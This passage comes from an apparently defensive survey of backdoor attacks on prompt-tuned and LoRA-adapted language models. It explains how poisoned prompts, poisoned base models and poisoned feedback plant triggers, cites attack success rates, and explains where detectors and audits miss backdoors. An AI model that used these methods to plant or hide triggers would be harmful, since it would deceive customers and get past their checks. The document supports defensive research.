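The design doesn't ensure that the backdoor stays dormant without the frame either. None of the three loss terms covers a picture with the trigger but no frame, so the model isn't trained to ignore the trigger in that case. The backdoor may still stay dormant, for example because the model learns to respond to the trigger only alongside a frame, but a new measurement is needed to support that claim.

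The backdoor still worked when the customer trained a patch in a fixed position instead of a frame, with an ASR of 97.28% for ResNet-18. When the attacker used STL-10, a different dataset of similar images, ASR was 97.64%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 54.16%, the same as with a clean model. When the attacker prepared the model with photographs of faces, ASR was 79.26% and accuracy was 11.50%, which is barely above guessing and too low to be useful.

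BadBone also works only if the customer follows the supplier's label mapping. The model has outputs for 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the mapping determines which ten of them stand for "airplane", "automobile" and so on. The attacker trains the trigger to raise one particular output, so a customer who assigns the outputs differently may never see the intended answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that inexperienced customers will follow the supplier's instructions. They tested only image models, so it remains open whether a language model can hold a backdoor that depends on a soft prompt.

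### What each route requires

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | How the attack takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAttack | The prompt wording on many training examples of one class | The customer's task | Someone uses the trigger wording |
| Manipulated scores | The scoring service or its raters | What the scores should reward | Through the revised prompt, without a trigger |
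| Fake scores | The text of some queries | Which queries draw harmful answers | Through the revised prompt, without a trigger |
| BToP, NOTABLE and UOR | The base model | Nothing about the task, though NOTABLE guesses its label words | Someone adds a trigger token to the input |
| BadBone | The base model and, in practice, the label mapping | The kind of task, with similar data | The customer trains a prompt, and someone adds the trigger |

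Fake scores require the least access, since any user can submit queries, but they work only if the provider feeds those queries to an optimiser, and the provider can read the resulting prompt. An attacker who poisons a base model has to persuade providers to download it, which is harder, but one successful upload can affect many services and tasks. In that case the provider can inspect only the model's weights. Prompt tuning saves computation by keeping those weights frozen, which also preserves the backdoor.

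## Theory: what a prompt can encode and what a buyer can verify

A poisoned soft prompt is the same for every input, but it must change the model's answer only when the trigger is present. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) analysed what trained vectors can do inside an attention layer, the part of a model that moves information between positions. They studied prefix-tuning, which adds vectors at every layer and can do anything a soft prompt can, so the limits they found also apply to soft prompts.

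### One trained vector in an attention layer

The output at position *i* of an attention layer is a weighted average of vectors from all positions. With a single attention head, adding one prefix vector *s* changes that output from *t_i* to

t_i′ = a_i · v + (1 − a_i) · t_i

The vector *v* is *s* multiplied by the model's frozen weights, so it is the same for every input. The number *a_i* is the share of attention that position *i* gives to the prefix. Apart from a scaling constant, it is

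a_i = exp(q_i · k) / [ exp(q_i · k) + Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j) ]

The model computes *q_i* from the token at position *i*, *k* from the prefix and *k_j* from each token *j* in the text. The prefix scales down position *i*'s attention to all the text tokens by the same factor, so it can't change their relative shares. It can only add a fixed vector, but the amount it adds depends on the token at position *i*, so the effect can be conditional.

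Suppose the exponentials for the text's tokens sum to 9. For an ordinary word with exp(q_i · k) = 1, *a_i* is 1/10. If training has turned *k* towards the vector *q* of "cf" so that the exponential there is 81, *a_i* is 81/90, or 0.9. With *v* = (0, 1) and *t_i* = (1, 0), the output is (0.9, 0.1) for the ordinary word and (0.1, 0.9) for "cf".

This marks the position of "cf", but the system reads its answer at the blank. In the first layer, adding "cf" to the text only adds a term to the denominator at the blank, so the blank gives the prefix slightly less attention than before. The signal needs a second layer to reach it. Petrov and his co-authors show that a prefix in one layer can change the attention pattern in the next. In their simplified model, the blank's attention score for word *j* includes the term

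a_j · (1 − a_blank) · c

where *c* measures how well the blank's first-layer output matches *v*. If *c* is 5 and *a_blank* is 0.1, this term is 0.45 for an ordinary word and 4.05 for "cf". With all other terms at zero, a blank that looks at eight ordinary words and "cf" gives "cf" 82% of its attention. Without the trigger, each of nine ordinary words would get 11%. TrojFSP's attention loss trains directly for a contrast of this kind.

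Each additional prefix vector adds another direction the output can move in. But Petrov's group found that the model divided attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input, so the extra directions went largely unused. This may be why a single poisoned token was enough for both PPT and TrojFSP.

### Old skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested these limits on small transformers. They trained one to sort ten digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort in descending order. Retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy, and a one-vector prefix gave 0%. The prefix could not make the model attend to the largest digits first. But when a model had already learned four tasks, a prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy.

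A prefix could also combine skills that the model had only learned separately. It reached 93% on sorting and then adding one, but 1% on counting how often each number occurred. In another model, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%.

A backdoor triggered by a rare word probably requires no new skill, since a pre-trained model can already distinguish "cf" from other tokens and fill a blank with "great". A prompt might not be able to encode a trigger such as an even number of commas if the model had never learned to count. However, the models studied were toy models, and a large language model has many more skills to combine.

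### Theorems about what prompts can express

Other theorems suggest that a prompt can make a model do almost anything, but most assume a special model. Petrov's group designed a transformer in which one trained vector sets the response to every one-token input. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25) makes the model answer token 3 with token 2 and everything else with token 1. Changing the last number to 0.5 changes only the answer to token 4, so an attacker could poison this prompt by altering one number. There are 256 ways to assign responses to the four inputs, and a one-token hard prompt could select at most four of them.

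The model has to be built to read its prompt as a table, and the vector needs one number for each token in the vocabulary. RoBERTa-large has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 1,024 numbers per vector.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved a broader result for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. For any limit on that rate and any permitted error, a single transformer can approximate every such function, given the right prompt. The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, numbers all the functions on the grid and builds a model that treats the prompt as the number of the function to run. Even with one input number and one output number, and ten grid points for each, there are 10 billion functions to choose from.

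Later proofs use simpler models. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a follow-up by Petrov's group, proves that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, given suitable weights. According to *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026), even a transformer with random, untrained weights almost surely has a soft prompt that approximates any given function in a certain class, and the accuracy depends on the prompt's length. But these theorems only prove that such a prompt exists. It may be far longer than 20 tokens, and gradient descent may not find it.

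Prompts also have proven limits. Wang and colleagues constructed two examples ending in the same token for which no single prompt, however long, makes a one-layer transformer produce both required outputs. They assume that the attention matrices have full rank and that few different inputs to the layer's final stage can give the same output.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that, for transformers of any depth, the number of arbitrary input-output pairs a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length. Nearly identical prompts have nearly identical effects, so prompts of a given length can have only a limited number of distinguishable effects, while the number of possible output lists grows exponentially with the number of pairs. They also calculated that, at BERT's vector size, one earlier universality proof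 would need a prompt size above 10^(10^640) to store two pairs of two tokens each.

None of these limits rules out a simple backdoor. They apply when output vectors must match their targets exactly or closely, and in Meyer's theorem the targets can all be unrelated. A simple backdoor only has to make one label word more likely than another, and it gives the same answer to every triggered input. The storage limit would matter more to an attacker who wanted a different false answer to each of thousands of questions.

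Hard prompts have stricter limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers with hard prompts of practical length. Very long prompts also tend to make a model give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token, which would prevent a trigger from working. Finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can find it efficiently in every case. But TrojLLM didn't need the best prompt, and its search found effective four-token prompts for tasks with one-word answers.

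### A formula for poisoned examples

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence. Pre-training gives the model expectations about which tasks are likely, and the prompt updates them by Bayes' rule. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, apply a similar idea to backdoors planted through worked examples. They assume that the model weighs two rules, the honest task θ₁ and the attack θ₂:

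P(y | S, x) = P(y | x, θ₁) · P(θ₁ | S, x) + P(y | x, θ₂) · P(θ₂ | S, x)

Here *S* is the set of examples in the prompt and *x* is the new input. If the examples are independent, and their inputs are equally likely under both rules, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ₁ | S) / P(θ₂ | S) = [ P(θ₁) / P(θ₂) ] · A^m · B^n

*A* compares how well the two rules predict the label of a poisoned example, *B* does the same for a clean example, and *m* and *n* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. Suppose the honest rule starts out ten times as likely as the attack rule, and each of four clean examples doubles those odds. The odds are then 160 to 1 in favor of the honest rule. If the honest rule gives a poisoned example's false label a probability of 0.05 and the attack rule gives it 0.95, each such example divides the odds by 19. The attack rule's weight is 11% after one poisoned example, 69% after two and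 98% after three.

The formula is less useful for ICLAttack, which leaves all labels correct. If the honest rule gives a correct label a probability of 0.9 and the attack rule gives it 1, ten poisoned examples divide the odds in favor of the honest rule by less than three. The trigger sentence appears only in negative reviews, which is a stronger clue, but Ren and colleagues leave the probability of the inputs out of their derivation.

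They offer some experimental support for the two-rule assumption. On OPT-1.3B, poisoned examples produced output probabilities similar to those from written instructions stating the two rules. However, their main theorem, an upper limit on the attack's success, is unsound. The proof treats the weights of the two rules as independent, although they add up to one. It also infers a claim about each input from an average over inputs. Under the paper's own assumptions, the upper limit equals the average success probability, so some inputs must exceed it unless all inputs have the same success probability.

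### Undetectable backdoors in outsourced training

Even a customer who knows that a prompt can hold a backdoor may find it impossible to check for one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their applications, such as altering a few digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

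The first theorem concerns a customer who can only query the classifier. If one-way functions exist, a provider can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient test based on queries can distinguish the backdoored version from the original. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

The construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The provider adds a circuit that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier's answer. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

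A customer who can read the weights might notice the circuit. The second theorem covers this white-box case, but only for certain training methods. The main one is random Fourier features, which produces the classifier

h(x) = sign( Σ_i w_i · cos( 2π( g_i · x + b_i ) ) )

An honest provider draws the vectors *g_i* at random and trains only the weights *w_i*. A dishonest one draws the *g_i* from a different distribution that depends on a secret vector. Adding the secret to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips the cosines' signs and therefore the classifier's answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. But anyone who sees an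 input before and after the change can recover the secret by subtracting one from the other.

### Why the theorems do not cover a short prompt

A prompt-tuning provider who runs the model could use the signature method directly, by adding the check to the software around it. A provider who only delivers a prompt for a public base model can't add a circuit, so the frozen model itself would have to check signatures. Its ordinary training probably didn't teach it to do that. A prompt of 20,480 numbers has ample room for a cryptographic key, but the universality theorems leave open whether any prompt could make the model check signatures, and nobody appears to have built one that does.

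The second theorem doesn't transfer directly either. It depends on secretly chosen random features that stay fixed while the provider trains the layer above them. In prompt tuning, the customer can compare the base model with the public copy, and gradient descent changes the prompt vectors. A proof for prompts would have to show that poisoned vectors look like honestly trained ones, which this theorem doesn't address.

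Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss having the provider prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof must cover the random numbers as well as the data, because tampering with the random numbers alone is enough for the second attack. For a small prompt, a customer with the data, code and random seed could repeat the tuning and compare the results. The customer can't do this if the provider keeps its data or methods secret, and access to those may be why the customer hired the provider.

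*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) contains a more encouraging result for customers. If the trigger rule enters training only through the examples' labels, as in PPT, the attacker's training procedure learns to recognise triggers from those examples. A customer with the same procedure and as many labelled examples from the same distribution can therefore train an equally good trigger detector. This means the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a customer to learn. The proof doesn't depend on which parameters are trained, so it also applies to prompts.

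Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's success and the customer's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. However, a customer needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may not exist before an attack. Against PPT on SST-2, the customer could need about 300 of these, plus ordinary examples, to match the attacker.

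### The cost of trying every trigger

If a customer tests 872 typical reviews and none activates a backdoor, the customer can be 95% confident that triggers occur in less than about 0.34% of such reviews. But the test doesn't protect against an attacker who adds the trigger on purpose.

The customer could instead try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 test inputs for each candidate, the number of queries is

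50,000^k × 20

for a trigger of *k* tokens in a fixed position. The last column assumes 1,000 queries per second.

| Trigger | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| Two tokens, in order | 50 billion | 19 months |
| Three tokens, in order | 2.5 quadrillion | 79,000 years |

A customer could save queries by first trying each candidate on two inputs and keeping only those that change both answers. Testing every two-token trigger this way would still take 5 billion queries. If the trigger works in only one position, as with some poisoned examples, the customer must also test each candidate in every possible position, which multiplies the number of queries by the number of positions.

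A trigger at the start of a text is itself a hard prompt that makes the system give the attacker's answer. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a string exists is NP-complete, even for a single input, so no shortcut is certain to work for every model. This result concerns the worst case. Gradient searches such as Wallace's do find triggers in real models without trying every string, and practical detectors rely on such shortcuts.

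A trigger can also work with an unpoisoned prompt, as TrojLLM's did, so the customer would need to test each suspicious string with a clean prompt too.

A customer cannot list every possible style trigger, because there is no complete list of styles and each style covers an unlimited number of texts. Rewriting a few reviews in biblical language might activate a backdoor triggered by that style, but only if the customer thought to try it. Even then, the result could be ambiguous, because a clean model often misclassifies such reviews too.

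## Tests of defences

### Reading the prompt

Anyone who reads a prompt can spot a rule such as "label any text that contains 'cf' as positive", and a language model can do this check. In 2026 Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as an auditor by giving it poisoned instructions from earlier attacks, along with clean counterparts, and asking for a one-word verdict on each. Some of the poisoned instructions stated their rule explicitly, with a word, a sentence structure or a topic as the trigger. Others came from BadChain and DarkMind, which interfere with step-by-step reasoning. DarkMind's trigger can be a symbol, such as a plus sign, in the model's own reasoning.

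GPT-5.4 caught all the explicit rules, missed BadChain and DarkMind 20% of the time, and raised no false alarms.

Customers often can't see an assistant's instructions, so the researchers also loaded the instructions into custom GPTs and asked each assistant whether it had a backdoor. This test still caught every explicit rule, but the miss rate for BadChain and DarkMind rose to 40%. Chen and colleagues describe the test as an audit of observable behaviour, but the assistants had no inputs to work on and had the instructions in their context, so they were probably just reading them. Because a dishonest provider would write those same instructions, an assistant's answer is weak evidence.

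The error rates are rough because each audit was repeated only five times, so a miss rate of 20% could come from a single wrong verdict on a single instruction. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than 1% of the time, an auditor would have to judge about 300 clean prompts without a false alarm. Chen and colleagues' automated attack, ARIA, usually produced instructions that passed such audits, so a prompt that passes may still be unsafe.

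An auditor also needs visible signs of a backdoor in the prompt. ICLAttack's worked examples have correct labels and no stated rule, and TrojLLM's prompts are gibberish, but so are clean prompts produced by the same kind of search. The GPT-5.4 test included neither kind of backdoored prompt.

### Detectors for trained parameters

Nobody can read a backdoor in a file of numbers, but a classifier may be able to learn what poisoned files look like. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, tried this on LoRA and four closely related methods. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin trained matrices:

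W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

The researchers trained 13,300 of these additions, called adapters, some clean and some with a backdoor. Their detector, PEFTGuard, stacks the ΔW of two attention matrices from every layer. For Llama-2-7B, the stack has 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers. A neural network then classifies the stack as clean or poisoned. The detector needs no trigger or input text, and the defender does not have to run the language model.

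On Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard correctly classified 98.3% to 100% of adapters as backdoored or clean, depending on the task and attack. The triggers included rare words, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and biblical style. On an instruction-following task, PEFTGuard scored 100%, while MNTD, an older detector, scored 51%.

For each task, Sun and colleagues used 80% of the adapters for training and the rest for testing, so the detector had already learned from many examples of the attack it was tested on. A defender who downloads an unknown adapter does not have those examples. Sun and colleagues report that PEFTGuard also transfers to unknown attacks, but its results in a later comparison were less favourable.

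That comparison comes from Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*. Their detector, also called Z-PEFT, works with summary statistics instead of raw weights. Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the strength of each. One of the statistics is the share of the strongest direction:

C = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … )

C is 0.8 if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 if they are 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor is often a simple link between a trigger and an answer, so training it may concentrate the change in a few directions. For every attention head in every layer, Z-PEFT computes 16 such statistics for each of the two updates and for their sum. For Llama-2-7B, this reduces a billion numbers to 49,152, which a linear classifier converts into a score.

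The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector faced | AUROC of Z-PEFT |
|---|---|
| Attacks and settings from its training | 0.999 |
| A new attack on AG's News, average of four | 0.943 |
| A new attack on instruction-following | 0.635 |
| An unfamiliar adapter method, AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

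With AdaLoRA, the detector scored the clean adapter as more suspicious than the poisoned one in about three quarters of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

PEFTGuard's average for new attacks on AG's News was 0.840. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours, after almost three passes through the data, so it might have done better with more training. Z-PEFT's accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers set the threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test. They also did not test an attacker who tries to make the statistics look normal.

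*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only 20 statistics, five for each of four attention matrices in a single layer. It made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. The test was easy, though, because the poisoned adapters had the same two triggers as those in training ("cf" and "Important update:"), and the researchers appear to have applied LoRA only to the layer that the detector examines. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%.

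When Pitzalis and colleagues tried this detector on new attacks, its average AUROC was 0.468, slightly worse than random guessing. The version they describe used only five statistics, so the result may not hold for the version with 20.

All three studies tested LoRA and its close relatives, not soft prompts, which have no ΔW to analyse. Someone could tune many clean and poisoned prompts and train a classifier on them in the same way. But the adapter results don't show whether poisoned prompts have a recognisable pattern, and TrojFSP's backdoor would affect only one of a prompt's 20 vectors.

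### Removing words and searching for triggers

Xue and colleagues, who devised the TrojLLM attack, suggest that a customer can test a hard prompt for it by deleting words and measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs. Because TrojLLM adds its tokens to a prompt that already works well, deleting some should lower accuracy only slightly, whereas a clean prompt should get much worse. A small drop would suggest poisoning, and the customer could then trim the prompt until accuracy falls sharply.

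On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, removing the added tokens would lower the poisoned prompt's clean accuracy by only 1.8 points. An unpoisoned four-token prompt and the poisoned prompt both scored 93.7%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the poisoning.

Xue and colleagues propose the test without giving a threshold or error rates, and false alarms could be common. Deng and colleagues found that two-token prompts without backdoors scored only 2.2 points lower on SST-2 than five-token ones. This small gap suggests that clean prompts may also contain dispensable tokens, although the two lengths came from separate searches rather than from deleting tokens from one prompt. The test also relies on TrojLLM adding tokens to a finished prompt, so it may miss prompts that an attacker builds differently.

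A service might instead try to prevent the attacker's search by returning labels without probabilities. When Xue and colleagues ran TrojLLM under that restriction, its average attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 across four models fell only from 94.9% to 93.7%.

Defenders can also search for triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how well such searches work. Their defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

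The simplest search inserts each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by attack success rate (ASR). This requires around 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had put the planted trigger in the pool, and they inserted each token in the position used during training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 would miss a one-token trigger about half the time and would never contain a phrase. The experiment therefore shows how clearly a trigger stands out once a defender tries it, but not how often a defender would find it.

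Three gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger. They returned strings that made the model misbehave but were unrelated to the backdoor, much like the adversarial triggers of Wallace and colleagues.

Unplanted weaknesses also make the token ranking harder to interpret. One backdoored Qwen3-4B model was supposed to classify requests as safe or unsafe, and 97% of random tokens were enough to flip its answer. That the planted trigger came first in that case means very little. To separate planted triggers from other weaknesses, Hughes and colleagues calculate a ratio for each candidate *c*:

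ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

Here σ₁ measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the effect of the model's weights on a behaviour such as refusal. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and almost none of the planted triggers. The method description gives a cutoff of 0.70, so the researchers may have chosen 0.80 after seeing the results. The filter therefore needs to be tested on new models.

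Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find, because phrases close in meaning to the trigger can also activate the backdoor. A backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with an attack success rate of up to 97%.

All of these backdoors were in the weights. But ranking tokens requires only the system's answers, so a customer could also use it to test a suspicious soft prompt.

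### Checking a suspect base model

Inspecting the prompt does not help when the backdoor is in the base model. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence for this case and tests it with P-tuning and P-tuning v2. Both methods train soft prompts, so this is prompt tuning in the strict sense.

LMSanitator, by Wei and colleagues, targets attacks like BToP, in which each trigger makes the base model produce a fixed output vector. Earlier detectors tried to reconstruct the trigger words from the model, but their searches rarely converged for these backdoors. LMSanitator searches for the unusual output instead.

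The defender takes ordinary sentences and inserts a few trainable vectors at random places among the word vectors. Gradient descent then adjusts these vectors until the model's output becomes abnormal. The vectors need not match real words, so they can change gradually, which makes the search much easier. Repeating the search produces more abnormal outputs, and a model that produces them is probably backdoored.

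The safest response is to choose another model. A customer who wants to keep this one can store the abnormal outputs and compare them with the model's output for each new text. A close match means the text probably contains a trigger, which LMSanitator then removes so that the system can classify the rest. This works because prompt tuning never changes the base model, so outputs found before tuning remain valid afterwards.

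Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 960 models, half of them backdoored, and it classified 92.8% correctly. In a more detailed test of 42 models with six backdoors each, it found 239 of the 252 backdoors. It also found 11 of the 12 backdoors in two models that the inventors of the NeuBA attack had published on Hugging Face. Removing triggers reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less in most cases.

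The attacks in these tests were NeuBA, POR and BToP, which all use output vectors set in advance. UOR, which learns its vectors during training, was not tested. BadBone-style backdoors are another possible gap, since they are meant to stay inactive until the customer has trained a prompt.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned prompts are rare. Suppose a prompt-sharing site has 10,000 prompts, 10 of them poisoned, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of clean prompts. The expected number of false alarms is

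9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Even if the detector catches all 10 poisoned prompts, only 10 of the 110 prompts it flags, or 9%, are poisoned. If it catches 8, the share is 7%.

The detector is still useful, because checking 110 prompts is much less work than checking 10,000. Running a different test on the flagged prompts, also with a 1% false alarm rate, would reduce the 100 false alarms to about one if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. But a prompt with odd wording could fail both. A 9% chance of a backdoor is probably reason enough for a customer to replace a flagged prompt, but hardly enough to accuse the uploader.

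Most of the published error rates are too imprecise for this calculation. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 clean adapters, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 6%, which would mean about 600 false alarms on the same site. If LMSanitator's errors were spread evenly between clean and backdoored models, it would wrongly flag roughly 720 in 10,000 clean models.

### Repairing the system

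The simplest repair for a poisoned soft prompt is to throw it away and tune a new one on clean data. If the base model matches the trusted public copy, this removes everything the attacker planted. The new prompt should start from new vectors, not the poisoned ones, because clean examples never contain the trigger, so training the poisoned vectors on them is unlikely to remove their response to it.

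Retuning takes little computation because a 20-token prompt for RoBERTa-large has only about 20,000 parameters to train. But it requires access to the base model and enough clean examples, and a customer who had both might not have hired a provider.

Wei and colleagues found that backdoors in the base model persisted under prompt tuning but gradually faded during full retraining as the amount of clean data increased. They cite an earlier result in which triggers became much less effective once customers retrained the model on more than 32,000 examples.

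A soft prompt can, however, be trained specifically to suppress a backdoor in the model. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, keep the backdoored model frozen and train two sets of vectors, a stand-in trigger *t* and a repairing prompt *p*:

min over p of E[ w · L(f(p ⊕ x), y) − min over t of L(f(p ⊕ t ⊕ x), y′) ]

Here *x* is an ordinary input with the correct label *y*, *y′* is the suspected target label, and *w* sets the balance between the two parts. The inner search looks for the stand-in trigger that best produces the target label despite the repairing prompt. The outer search adjusts the prompt so that even this trigger fails, while ordinary inputs keep their correct labels.

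In practice, the two searches alternate. After each round of improving *t*, the defender trains *p* to give the correct label with *t* present. An extra loss term keeps the model's internal vector for ordinary inputs close to what it would be without the prompt. The defender must identify the target label, by trying each label and comparing how strong and stable the resulting backdoor is, but does not need to recover the real trigger.

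The table shows results for 100 backdoored DistilBERT models that sort product reviews, and for BERT-based models on SST-2.

| Backdoor | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, repaired with 2 examples | 88.4% | 75.9% | 91.1% | 15.9% |
| Product reviews, repaired with 4 examples | 88.4% | 75.2% | 91.1% | 10.6% |
| SST-2, changed vector of one word (EP) | 90.6% | 90.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
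| SST-2, fixed output vectors (NeuBA) | 92.0% | 91.4% | 60.8% | 10.3% |
| SST-2, generated natural text (TrojanLM) | 91.0% | 85.6% | 87.7% | 34.9% |
| SST-2, sentence structure | 90.5% | 89.1% | 90.8% | 55.9% |

The repair lowered accuracy on product reviews by more than 12 points, a large loss, though DBS, an older method that retrains the weights, lost 24 points with two examples. Sentence-structure triggers still worked more than half the time after the repair. The stand-in trigger is a series of up to ten vectors added to the text, which may poorly imitate a trigger that rearranges the whole sentence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the repair is often incomplete and recommend combining it with other defences.

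Sun and colleagues got their best repair of a backdoored LoRA adapter from fine-mixing, which blends the backdoored weights with the original ones and then trains on clean data. With 2,500 clean reviews per class, it reduced the attack success rate on IMDB film reviews from 100% to 7.2% and left clean accuracy at 96.12%. A soft prompt has no original version in the public model to blend with, so the method can't be applied to it directly.

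Deleting parts of a backdoored model is less reliable. Hughes and colleagues found that removing half of the attention heads reduced the ASR of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the layers that process each position separately reduced it to 7%. In both cases, the models lost roughly a quarter of their score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made answers negative, removing 90% of a model raised the ASR from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the MMLU score fell to chance.

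### Auditing a provider's training

A customer who distrusts the provider may want proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for providing such proof. The customer supplies the data and training settings, and the provider keeps its model secret.

The system relies on hashes, short fingerprints of data that change if the data changes. Before training, the provider publishes a hash of the base model. It then divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer, so it cannot later change those numbers without the hashes failing to match.

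After training, the customer picks some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment, which is a part of a processor that the machine's operator can't tamper with, repeats the calculations in those blocks. It then compares the results with the saved numbers, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer learns only whether the results match, so the model stays secret.

If the provider tampered with *k* blocks and the customer checks a random fraction π of all blocks, the chance of catching the provider is approximately

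P(detect) ≈ 1 − (1 − π)^k

Suppose the provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10 at random. Each check has a 90% chance of landing on an unaltered block, so the chance that all 10 miss the tampering is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the customer catches the provider about 65% of the time. If the provider tampered with only one block, the chance of detection falls to 1%.

Random checks are weak against a small, well-placed change. To catch poisoned data, Jin and colleagues recommend checking the model's input block at every training step. They expect this to make detection almost certain, because the provider can't train on extra examples without passing them through that block.

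Keeping the records made training 11% to 36% slower on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, depending on block size. The records took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, and each check took 21 to 122 seconds. Jin and colleagues applied the system to full retraining and LoRA. With a soft prompt, the provider would have far fewer changing parameters to save but would still have to record what passes between the layers.

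AFTUNE can also check individual answers from a provider that runs the model, but only if the model calculates with 32-bit numbers. With the less precise 16-bit format that Jin and colleagues tested, rounding differences were large enough to hide an attacker's changes.

This kind of audit cannot show whether the agreed data are clean. If an outsider has poisoned the customer's dataset, an honest provider will pass every check and deliver a backdoored system. The audit also does not help when the provider trains on its own private data, because there is no agreed dataset to check against.

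### Matching defences to attackers

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another stage. Prompt tuning has the same problem, because replacing a poisoned prompt does not protect a customer from a poisoned base model. The table matches defences to the five attacker positions, with separate rows for providers that return a prompt and providers that run the model.

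| Attacker | Defences that could help | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning provider that returns a prompt | Language-model auditor for readable prompts; trigger search; retuning on the customer's own clean data; AFTUNE if the customer supplied the training data | The weight detectors were tested on LoRA-type adapters, not soft prompts |
| Tuning provider that runs the model | AFTUNE for training and answers; trigger search through queries | The customer may be unable to see the prompt |
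| Uploader to a prompt-sharing site | Language-model auditor; token removal for prompts built like TrojLLM's; trigger search; retuning; PEFTGuard or Z-PEFT if the upload is a LoRA-type adapter | Unfamiliar attacks, and many false alarms if poisoned uploads are rare |
| Contributor of training data or feedback | Checks for false labels; auditor for prompts written by an optimiser; highlighting around user queries; trigger search | AFTUNE confirms only that the provider used the agreed data |
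| Supplier of the base model | LMSanitator; trigger search; PromptFix; a different base model | A new prompt leaves the backdoor in place |
| User of a query-only interface (API) | The same checks as for an uploader, if the user shares a poisoned prompt | Triggers that work without a poisoned prompt; withholding probabilities hardly hinders the search |

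## Evidence from services in use

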